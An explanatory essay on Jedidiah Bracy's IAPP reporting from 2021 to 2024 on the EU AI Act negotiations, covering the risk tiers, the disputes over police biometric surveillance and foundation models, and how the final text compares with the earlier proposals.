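# Jedidiah Bracy's IAPP reporting on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

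## Who Bracy writes for, and how the AI Act was made

Jedidiah Bracy is the editorial director of the IAPP, a membership body for privacy professionals, and the host of its interview series, *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*. From late 2021 to the spring of 2024, Bracy followed the making of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in news stories and recorded conversations with people negotiating it. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to companies and public bodies across industries, and its requirements are stricter for more dangerous uses of AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments took until 2024 to agree on a text and adopt it.

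### The IAPP and its readers

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) was founded in 2000. It trains and certifies people who look after personal data for companies and public authorities, runs conferences for them and publishes news. According to its website, it has more than 90,000 members in 155 countries. An older background note, Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, gives 45,000, so the membership has at least doubled since.

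Bracy is the IAPP's editorial director. According to the staff profile, *Jedidiah Bracy*, the job includes overseeing the *Privacy Advisor*, which carries the association's longer original reporting, a daily digest of privacy news, and regional newsletters for Canada, Europe, Latin America, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. European AI law was one of many subjects Bracy covered, and the same profile lists pieces on transatlantic data transfers, British data protection reform, California's privacy agency and the fines against Meta. The IAPP's staff list also shows that Bracy holds two of the association's own certificates, one in European and one in US privacy law.

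Many of Bracy's readers had spent years putting the GDPR into effect, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, and were likely to be given the AI Act as well. They would have to find out which of their employer's systems the new law covers, who in the organization is responsible for them, what paperwork it requires and from what date. In the week of the Commission's proposal, an unsigned IAPP newsletter quoted Dan Whitehead, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, who thought the rules might be "of real consequence to the privacy profession". That November, Bracy's *The future of data protection in the EU's digital market strategy* (2021), a report from the IAPP's Brussels congress, urged privacy professionals to watch the whole package of new EU digital laws. One speaker was Helena Koning, Mastercard's data protection officer for Europe, who holds two IAPP certificates and is a fair example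 of the reader Bracy had in mind. She feared that the package could create "more requirements than freedoms".

Holders of IAPP certificates have to earn continuing-education credits, and the IAPP counts Bracy's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* (2022) toward them.

The IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral", which, in Grant Thornton's account, means that it does not advocate or lobby for any position on privacy policy. It also sells AI governance courses and a textbook on the subject. At the top of its home page, just above the statement of neutrality, it has at different times advertised the textbook and a course in Dublin in June 2026. It began moving into this market while the Act was still being negotiated. Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance* (2023) reports that in May 2023 the IAPP formed an AI advisory board with leaders from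 Google, Microsoft and IBM, having seen an opening in the question of who would oversee AI inside companies once the rules were in place. The IAPP's mission, which in Grant Thornton's older note concerned only the privacy profession, now also covers AI governance and what the IAPP calls digital responsibility.

The IAPP has an interest in the AI Act. A law that obliges firms to classify, document and monitor their AI creates work for the people the IAPP trains, and some of its advisers work for companies that build systems the law regulates. This doesn't make the association a lobby for a strict law or a lax one, and Bracy's stories show little sign of advocacy. His 2022 article on Parliament's negotiations presents the views of both Access Now, a digital-rights group that wanted a broader law, and DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that worried about how companies would comply. If the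 IAPP's interest shows anywhere, it is in the choice of subject. When the draft text leaked in January 2024, two of Bracy's colleagues searched it for clauses on training and qualifications, and their findings fill a good part of the IAPP's *EU AI Act: Draft consolidated text leaked online*. A general newspaper would probably not have focused on those clauses, but they were useful to readers who had to staff a compliance team.

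### From proposal to law

The Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. The top tier consists of prohibited practices. Tielemans (2021), in *A look at what's in the EU's newly proposed regulation on AI*, counted four in the Commission's proposal, including social scoring by public authorities and, with broad exceptions, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and more, and have passed a check called a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or part of a product, that EU safety law already covers (such as a lift, toy or medical device), or if its use is listed in the Act's annex, as hiring, education, border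 control and policing are. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and the law leaves the rest largely alone. Real systems can be hard to classify. An unsigned IAPP explainer (2023) cited a study of more than 100 AI systems by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence, which put about 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low or minimal one, but could not determine the tier of about 40%.

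Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law like the AI Act. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament then amend the proposal separately. Both must approve the same text before it can become law. Most of Bracy's reporting covers the effort to reconcile their two versions.

The Commission published a preparatory policy paper in February 2020, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Tielemans expected the road to adoption to be "bumpy and long". The Council agreed its position before Parliament did. The Czech government, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, released a draft on 11 November 2022, and in December ministers adopted a "general approach", the Council's term for a common negotiating position.

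Parliament took another half a year. Its internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file, and each supplied a co-rapporteur, a member who leads the work on a bill. Brando Benifei of Italy represented the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania represented the civil liberties committee. Benifei told an IAPP audience that this arrangement was rare and was chosen because AI is complex. Members proposed more than 3,300 amendments, by Bracy's account a few hundred more than for the GDPR. In November 2022, Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss and became one of Bracy's regular sources, expected the full Parliament to vote by the end of March 2023. It voted on 14 June 2023, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023).

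The trilogues opened that evening. In these talks, negotiators for Parliament and the Council work toward a common text in private, with the Commission taking part, so reporters depend on what participants tell them or leak. Bracy relied mainly on the IAPP's own events, where Tudorache, Benifei and Zenner came to speak, and on Luca Bertuzzi, a technology journalist at the news site Euractiv, whose scoops from the talks appear in many of Bracy's stories.

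Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and a new Commission would follow, so a bill that wasn't finished in time could easily have been delayed by a year or more. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, after two very long sessions in one week. The IAPP (2023) gave that date in its introduction to Bracy's interview with Bertuzzi about the deal.

A political agreement settles the main points but not the full legal text. Officials spent the next weeks writing that text, and their draft leaked on 22 January 2024. On 2 February it was approved by Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. Ambassadors do not adopt laws, but by approving the text they assured Parliament that their governments would accept it if the members voted for it unchanged. The plenary did so on 13 March, as Andrews reported in *European Parliament approves landmark AI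 Act, looks ahead to implementation*. Lawyer-linguists then checked that the text had the same meaning in all the EU's official languages. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, the regulation is dated 13 June, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August, with most of its obligations to apply later, in stages.

### The stories and interviews

Copies of several IAPP stories carry no author's name, so it is not always clear which ones Bracy worked on. The best evidence is the list of contributions on Bracy's staff profile. It gives headlines but no co-authors, so Bracy may have worked on some of those stories with a colleague. In the list below, "signed" means that the piece carries Bracy's name, and "on the profile" means that only the profile's headline list links it to Bracy.

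- November 2021: the report from the Brussels congress, which mentions the draft AI law only in passing. The IAPP named Bracy as its reporter in a digest, *The EU's digital market strategy and the future of data protection* (2021).
- 16 December 2021: a podcast with Bertuzzi, *From the AI Act to the DSA* (2021), on the Act and its sister laws for data and online platforms. The IAPP names Bracy as the interviewer.
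- November 2022: the long article on Parliament's negotiations. Signed.
- Late 2022: a podcast with Tudorache. It is on the profile, and in the episode description that the IAPP published Bracy writes in the first person about meeting Tudorache in the latter's office.
- 14 June 2023: *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, a news story on Parliament's position. On the profile.
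- Early November 2023: *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* (2023), a news story built on Zenner's remarks at an IAPP conference in Boston. On the profile, where the headline lacks the first "EU".
- Mid-November 2023: *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a news story from that year's Brussels congress. On the profile.
- November 2023: a podcast, *Dragoș Tudorache and Kai Zenner discuss EU AI Act negotiations* (2023). Signed.
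- 6 December 2023, with a later update: *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). The profile has a slightly different headline, "After marathon trilogue, fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment". The IAPP revised the story after the talks had run for 22 hours, which probably explains the change.
- 11 December 2023: the podcast with Bertuzzi on the political agreement. The IAPP names Bracy as the interviewer.
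- December 2023: "EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation", a written report on the same agreement. On the profile.
- 22 January 2024: the news story on the leaked draft. On the profile.
- 2 February 2024: *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, on the Coreper vote. In a digest the IAPP credited it to Bracy and Caitlin Andrews, then a staff writer.
- 1 May 2024: a podcast, *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*, with Laura Caroli, who was Parliament's lead technical negotiator and Benifei's adviser. The IAPP names Bracy as the interviewer.

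The profile lists nine written pieces and five podcasts. Eight of the fourteen date from the three months between early November 2023 and the Coreper vote, when the law was in real danger. No headline covers the Council's general approach of December 2022, and every podcast guest except Bertuzzi, a journalist, worked on Parliament's side. Bracy's audience therefore heard Tudorache's view of the governments' demands far more often than the governments' view of his. The list ends with the podcast of 1 May 2024, three weeks before the Council's final vote, so it doesn't show whether Bracy reported that vote.

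Colleagues covered several turning points. Jetty Tielemans, then a research fellow at the IAPP, analyzed the Commission's proposal in 2021, and Bracy's profile lists nothing on the subject from that time. The 2023 explainer on the state of the negotiations has no byline and is not on Bracy's list. Isabelle Roccia, the association's managing director for Europe, wrote her own assessment of the December deal, *A view from Brussels*, and Andrews alone reported Parliament's vote of March 2024.

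Bracy has continued to cover the law since its adoption. Caroli returned to the podcast in December 2025, when, according to the IAPP's introduction, the Commission wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems. In spring 2026 he wrote two reports, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* and *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, on the negotiations that led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that postponed those rules.

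## Which AI uses to restrict: the risk tiers and biometric surveillance

Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's co-rapporteur, told Bracy in November 2022 that 80 to 90% of AI activity would fall outside the AI Act. He expected AI to drive a new industrial revolution and thought it reasonable to regulate only high-risk uses. In his article on the interview, Bracy put employment, credit and health care at the top of the high-risk tier. An organization with a high-risk system would have to carry out an impact assessment, keep records and meet transparency obligations.

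Tudorache gave no source for the figure, and it is hard to check. The study by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence, which the IAPP cited the following year, is consistent with his figure only if almost none of the systems the researchers couldn't classify are high-risk.

Bracy also wrote that "only high-risk systems would be regulated", which is too narrow. The article covers the bans two paragraphs later but omits the systems that carry only transparency duties. A company whose only AI was a customer-service chatbot could have concluded from the article that it had no obligations, when it would have had to tell customers they were talking to a machine.

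Parliament had to define AI before anyone could sort systems into risk tiers. Kai Zenner insisted on a narrow definition because a broad one would overlap with existing laws. Caterina Rodelli, a policy analyst at Access Now, feared that a narrow one would leave out harmful systems and turn the Act into a "paper tiger". Tudorache wanted to avoid a definition that covered virtually all software, and said most of Parliament agreed.

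Zenner and Alberto Di Felice of DIGITALEUROPE also objected that the Commission had put product safety and fundamental rights into one law. Di Felice pointed out that lifts would be high-risk although they threaten nobody's fundamental rights. Zenner gave the example of eye surgery in which AI guides the operation more precisely than a doctor could. High-risk systems need human oversight, and Zenner argued that a doctor who stepped in might harm the patient. The final Act kept both kinds of risk in the high-risk tier and still required human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, later partly addressed the critics' concerns. Under it, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would probably escape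 the high-risk tier on this test, while software that controls the lift's brakes would not.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its list of bans went well beyond the Commission's. The table compares both lists with the law as adopted in 2024, using Certifico's copy of the amendments, the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and the text of Article 5 at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

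| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people into harmful decisions | Ban on subliminal techniques | Ban also covers deliberate manipulation and deception | As Parliament |
| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Ban for age and disability | Ban also covers personality traits and social or economic situation | Ban for age, disability and social or economic situation |
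| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | No ban | Ban on systems using profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Mass collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
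| Sorting people by sensitive traits, using biometric data | No ban | Ban; traits include gender, race, citizenship, religion and politics | Ban for race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, with a carve-out for police |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
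| Remote biometric identification from recordings | No ban | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a judge's approval | No ban; high-risk |

The IAPP's report of the vote covered Parliament's new bans except the one on biometric searches of recordings. The omission matters because investigators would use such searches to look for a suspect in CCTV footage after a crime. The real-time ban was the contested one, and members of the European People's Party, the large centre-right group, were still arguing over it in the last week before the vote.

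The same report described the Act as including "outright bans of high-risk AI applications". The Act permits the systems it calls high-risk and attaches duties to them, though the report's wording is reasonable in ordinary English. An employer who took it literally would have concluded that its recruitment software was about to become illegal. Later in the report, the IAPP used the term correctly.

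Parliament also lengthened the high-risk list. The IAPP mentioned systems that could influence voters and the recommender systems of social media companies with more than 45 million users. According to the European Parliament's summary, the additions also included systems that monitor students for cheating in tests, decide who is eligible for health and life insurance, or classify emergency calls. The final law kept the voter-influence systems on the list but dropped the recommender systems.

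People affected by AI were to gain two rights. They could complain to a national authority if they thought a system relating to them broke the rules, and they could get an explanation from organizations for decisions that rested on high-risk AI and significantly affected their fundamental rights. The IAPP reported both, but not two other rights that Parliament had rejected. According to Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*, members voted down a right to an explanation for all AI systems and a right for public-interest organizations to bring complaints. The two individual rights stayed in the final Act as Articles 85 and 86.

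Access Now called the vote historic, but Rodelli objected that Parliament had not banned AI systems used in migration. In her view, this showed that the EU did not seek to protect migrants' fundamental rights.

### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Access Now's other objection concerned Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk. The IAPP quoted the group's complaint about a "self-assessment based carve out", a phrase from *Big wins, but gaps remain*, its response to the committee vote in May. But the IAPP didn't explain how the carve-out worked, so readers could hardly judge how much it mattered.

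The Commission's proposal automatically classified any system with a purpose listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council and Parliament each added a second test, as Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* explains. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to include only systems that posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer who saw no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would then have three months to respond.

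118 organizations supported the statement when AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) appeared that September. They argued that the company deciding a system's risk classification would be the one with the most to gain from a low one. They expected countries to interpret the test differently and authorities to lack the staff to check the assessments, which would give unscrupulous developers an advantage over careful ones. They asked legislators to restore the Commission's automatic rule.

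There is still a good case for a second test, because Annex III sorts systems by purpose and some software in a sensitive area does trivial work. Under the automatic rule, a program that only files job applications by date might have needed the same paperwork as one that rejects applicants. That would conflict with Tudorache's aim of regulating only the uses that pose high risks.

The final law kept self-assessment but tied it to conditions. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the Annex III list stays out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

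- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider who relies on one of the conditions must document the reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the documentation if they ask.

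Suppose a company sells recruitment software in two versions. The basic version copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form. This looks like a narrow procedural task, so the company can write down its reasons, register the product and sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements. The second version ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job. Predicting a person's performance at work from personal data is profiling under the GDPR, so this version is high-risk even if the company thinks it poses little danger. Having a recruiter make the final choice does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk tier, according to the Commission guidance reported in Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026).

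The third version flags finished shortlists that depart from the firm's usual pattern. It seems to meet the third condition, but if it also tracks how each recruiter behaves, it may be profiling the recruiters. A data protection officer would be well placed to notice this, since the test for profiling comes from the GDPR.

Access Now did not get the automatic rule it argued for. The final version's procedure is even looser than Parliament's, because a provider doesn't have to give an authority three months to respond before going ahead. But its criteria are stricter, since a provider can't simply declare the risk insignificant, and the profiling rule denies the exemption to many of the systems that most worried critics. In 2026 the European Union reduced the information that providers must enter in the database but kept the duties to register and document.

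### The dispute over police use

A remote biometric identification system compares the people in view with a database, and its operator does not know in advance whether the person sought will be there. A real-time system makes the match without significant delay. To find one person in a railway station, it has to scan everyone who walks through. Parliament's amendments expressly excluded verification such as unlocking a phone, where the phone checks one face against one stored face.

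Bracy's 2022 article described a "chasm" between Parliament and the governments over this technology. Brando Benifei, the other co-rapporteur, said Parliament would strengthen the Commission's ban while the Council was moving in the opposite direction, and he predicted tough negotiations. Rodelli wanted a ban with no exceptions.

The IAPP's stories report what the Council wanted, but none quotes a minister or police official in support of it. According to LAist's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), a report by the Associated Press, governments wanted to use the technology against serious crimes such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist attacks. In an abduction or an imminent attack, searching recordings the next day may be too late. A total ban would stop the police even where a judge had found the search justified, although courts in many countries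 can authorize other serious intrusions, such as phone tapping. Opponents answer that the police can't scan for one suspect without scanning everybody else, and that cameras and software installed for emergencies remain in place afterwards. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether a court's control over each use is enough protection.

A year later the two sides had hardly moved. In mid-November 2023 the IAPP reported from its Brussels congress that member states were pushing for more exceptions. Tudorache said in an interview there that Parliament's position had not changed. Benifei told the audience that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", because a growing surveillance state must not stifle democracy. His "too much" suggests he already expected to concede something. On 24 November the Spanish presidency sent the law enforcement part of its proposals to the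 member states' ambassadors, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations enter critical stretch* (2023).

Police use was still holding up the talks when negotiators broke off on 7 December. The IAPP (2023) wrote that the Council had reportedly pressed Parliament to accept a package deal "extremely close to the Council position". Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the document "an absolute disgrace" and said Parliament could not accept it. Iverna McGowan, Europe director of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, another digital-rights group, urged policymakers not to make a deal for its own sake. France was also leading a group of countries that wanted a broad exemption for military and defence systems, including those run by contractors. The final Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it.

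The deal came the next day and included the exceptions the governments wanted. Benifei told the Associated Press that Parliament had accepted some compromises but that the result was "overall very good". Leufer said huge flaws remained.

### What the final Article 5 allows

On 11 December EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), from a US privacy group, concluded from press reports that the negotiators had moved real-time biometric surveillance into the high-risk category. That would have made police use lawful in general, subject to requirements. The final Article 5 works the other way round: it forbids police use in public places unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. They are

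- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of the crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police can use the system only if their country has passed a law permitting it. A country may choose not to, or may permit only some of the purposes. To look for an abducted child in a station, for example, the police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database. They then need approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. Whichever body decides must be satisfied that the search is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people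 it targets. It must weigh the harm that would follow if the police did not use the system, which was the governments' argument for allowing it, against the consequences for everyone whose face the cameras scan.

In urgent cases, the police may start using the system at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output. The police must also report each use to the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the Act.

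The governments got what they wanted on the central question, which was whether the police could use biometric surveillance. The Act keeps the Commission's structure, a ban with listed exceptions, and the final clause opens in almost the same words as the 2021 proposal. Parliament did better on the other bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the adopted Act has more bans than the Commission proposed, although the table shows that negotiators cut back several of Parliament's additions, most often where they would have bound the police.

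Parliament's ban on real-time biometric identification would also have applied to private companies, but the final ban covers only law enforcement. A supermarket that wants to recognize known shoplifters at the door must therefore look first to the GDPR's rules on biometric data, which Article 5 expressly leaves in force. Privacy professionals in business had more reason to care about this change than about the police exceptions, which took up most of the coverage.

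The Digital Omnibus left all eight original bans unchanged and added two. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

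The new bans also cover general image generators. A provider breaks the law if the system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes to the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this. People and organizations that use a system break the law only if they use it to produce such material.

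## Foundation models: the dispute that nearly stopped the talks

The AI Act's risk tiers depend on what the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, calls "specific uses of AI", but a foundation model has no specific use. Its developer trains it on broad data and other companies build products on it, so Bareis, in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, calls such models the main building block for more specialized applications. The same language model may draft emails for a travel agency and rank job applicants for a bank. Only the ranking is high-risk, and the model's developer may never know about that use. The company that sells the ranking tool would have to vouch for training data it has mostly never seen.

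The 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how the Council's drafts grew stricter as the presidency passed from one country to the next. Slovenia's draft covered general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a purpose the law regulated. France's draft applied some duties to general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech draft applied all the high-risk duties.

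Parliament went further in June 2023 with a new Article 28b, which applied to every foundation model regardless of risk tier. Before releasing a model, a provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It had to examine its training data for bias, test the model's performance and cybersecurity, write documentation for the companies building on the model, and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models, which produce text or images, also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

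Parliament defined foundation models separately from general-purpose AI systems, which are working systems that people can adapt to many purposes. Under that distinction, GPT-4, made by the US company OpenAI, is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it.

### The breakdown of 10 November

In October a compromise seemed close. After the trilogue of 24 October, the IAPP (2023) relayed a Euractiv report that negotiators had developed general guidance on "enhanced" foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven describe a tiered approach that would impose the strictest duties only on the most powerful models, most of them made outside Europe. Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike.

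Spain, which then held the Council presidency, put the idea into a draft on 5 November. Every provider would have to document what its model could and could not do and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) lists the criteria under discussion: the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), computing resources and benchmark results.

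The talks broke down on Friday 10 November. According to the IAPP, France and Germany wanted the planned approach to foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Accounts published later that month also list Italy among the objecting governments. Kohn and van Neerven place the governments' objections at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November. There were probably two meetings, since Parliament does not normally sit in the Council's working groups. Kai Zenner's account to the IAPP supports 10 November as the date of the walkout, because he spoke of "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room".

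France and Germany opposed the Spanish presidency's tiered approach, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reported. The introduction to Bracy's podcast on the crisis is misleading when it says that they pushed back on Parliament's draft position. The dispute was first of all among the governments, and it stopped the talks because Spain could no longer promise Parliament that the Council would support Spain's offer.

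### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the case against binding rules

The IAPP's stories attribute the reversal only to the fear that the Act would hurt European companies such as Mistral, a French startup. By December the IAPP was writing that the rules might effectively "kill" European AI startups. Neither story quotes a French or German official.

In a joint paper summarized by DLA Piper, France, Germany and Italy made a broader case for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of "untested norms". They argued that a risk-based law should regulate applications of a technology, not the technology itself. Under their plan, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4 (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). They also had a commercial reason, because new duties might slow European developers just as they were starting to catch up with their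 American rivals. The Europeans were well behind in computing power, money, data and talent, and Aleph Alpha, a German company, had only just secured a funding commitment of $500 million.

Meyer suspected national favouritism. SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O, who led Mistral's lobbying, had been President Macron's digital economy minister until the year before.

Axel Voss, the German member Zenner worked for, rejected the plan. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament was already asking for. Europe's creative industries also wanted binding rules, so that developers would have to disclose where their training data came from. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would be seen as "a historic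 failure".

The startup argument was much stronger against Parliament's June text than against the Spanish draft. Article 28b of Parliament's text would have given a young company the same duties as OpenAI. The Spanish draft asked most providers only for documentation and compliance with copyright law, which already bound them. The draft could still have hurt Mistral later if the company had grown into the upper tier. But unlike the Spanish draft, the three governments' alternative would have left a company building on someone else's model dependent on a voluntary promise for the information it needed to meet its own legal duties.

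On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept two tiers. All providers would describe their models in documents called model cards, and providers of models that posed a systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would face extra monitoring. The text provided for codes of practice but did not mention penalties. Parliament's negotiators replied on 24 November that they could accept codes only as a supplement to binding transparency rules for all foundation models. Three days later another technical meeting ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

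### What Zenner and Tudorache told the IAPP

The IAPP's annual congress in Brussels began a few days after the walkout, so Bracy could question two of the people involved while the talks were stalled. On Wednesday 15 November, Zenner put the Act's chance of passing before the elections at 50%. He said that if the IAPP had asked him the previous Friday, he would have answered "maybe 0% or 10%".

These odds are a negotiator's impression, and Zenner, who was on Parliament's side, had some reason to remind governments that the law could fail. He had also been wrong before, about the date of Parliament's vote. Still, the jump from almost nothing to an even chance in five days suggests that Parliament's negotiators took Spain's attempt to mediate seriously.

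Dragoș Tudorache sorted the remaining disputes into three "buckets": police use of biometric identification, the division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU, and foundation models. He called foundation models the "most difficult" and said there were "strong forces at play". He and Zenner described the three disputes as linked. Tudorache said the negotiators would have to solve them in parallel. This allowed them to trade a concession on one for a gain on another, but it also meant that an agreement on foundation models alone could not save the Act.

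Tudorache called 6 December "the last date". Parliament had reserved the whole day and, if necessary, the whole night. He expected the process to take longer if the negotiators failed then, but he was optimistic.

### The December sessions

Negotiators began on Wednesday 6 December and talked for 22 hours. Expectations were so high that the Council and Parliament had both announced press conferences for early the next morning, and the Council's website briefly listed an agreement that had not been reached, as the IAPP reported. On Thursday morning Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced "lots of progress" and a pause until nine o'clock on Friday. An anonymous participant told Reuters that they were exhausted and needed sleep before they could reassess the texts.

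By early Thursday, the negotiators had provisional terms on foundation models, and police use of AI had become the main obstacle to a deal. Reuters had seen a document under which the Commission would keep a list of models that posed a systemic risk, and providers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of the content used to train them.

Bloomberg Law's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023) adds that some negotiators dozed off and that the coffee machine was used until it broke. According to its sources, Breton opposed a long break because it would give lobbyists more time. The negotiators reached the political agreement on Friday 8 December, after another round of bargaining.

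The IAPP's report of 7 December describes foundation models as "also known as general purpose AI systems". Parliament's text distinguished the two, as did the Commission's compromise, which renamed foundation models "general-purpose AI models". The confusion is understandable, since the official vocabulary had changed over the previous month. But the distinction was central to the dispute, because the three governments and Parliament disagreed about whether the law should cover GPT-4 itself or only products such as ChatGPT. Readers who took the terms as synonyms could not have understood the French and German position. They might also have concluded that a company offering a chatbot built on OpenAI's model would have to summarize the training data, when that duty belongs to OpenAI.

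### The rules in the final Act

The final Act has two tiers, as the October compromise did. The table compares it with the earlier proposals.

| Text | Duties for all models | Extra duties for the most powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation, registration | None; the same duties for all |
| Spanish presidency, 5 November 2023 | Documentation, proof of copyright compliance | Registration, systemic-risk assessment, audits |
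| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct | None |
| Commission, 19 November 2023 | Model cards | Additional monitoring |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting, cybersecurity |

Both provisional terms that Reuters reported are in the final Act: the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and providers must publish the summaries.

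A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much text, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

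Compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and the Act lets classifications be corrected in both directions. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Act sets a criterion, as Parliament had wanted, and lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were then making models with systemic risk.

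France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation. The Act provides for codes of practice, but a provider that does not join one must meet the same legal duties in another way. It can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Smaller developers gained relief from Article 28b's risk assessments, but Parliament had already conceded that in October, before the crisis.

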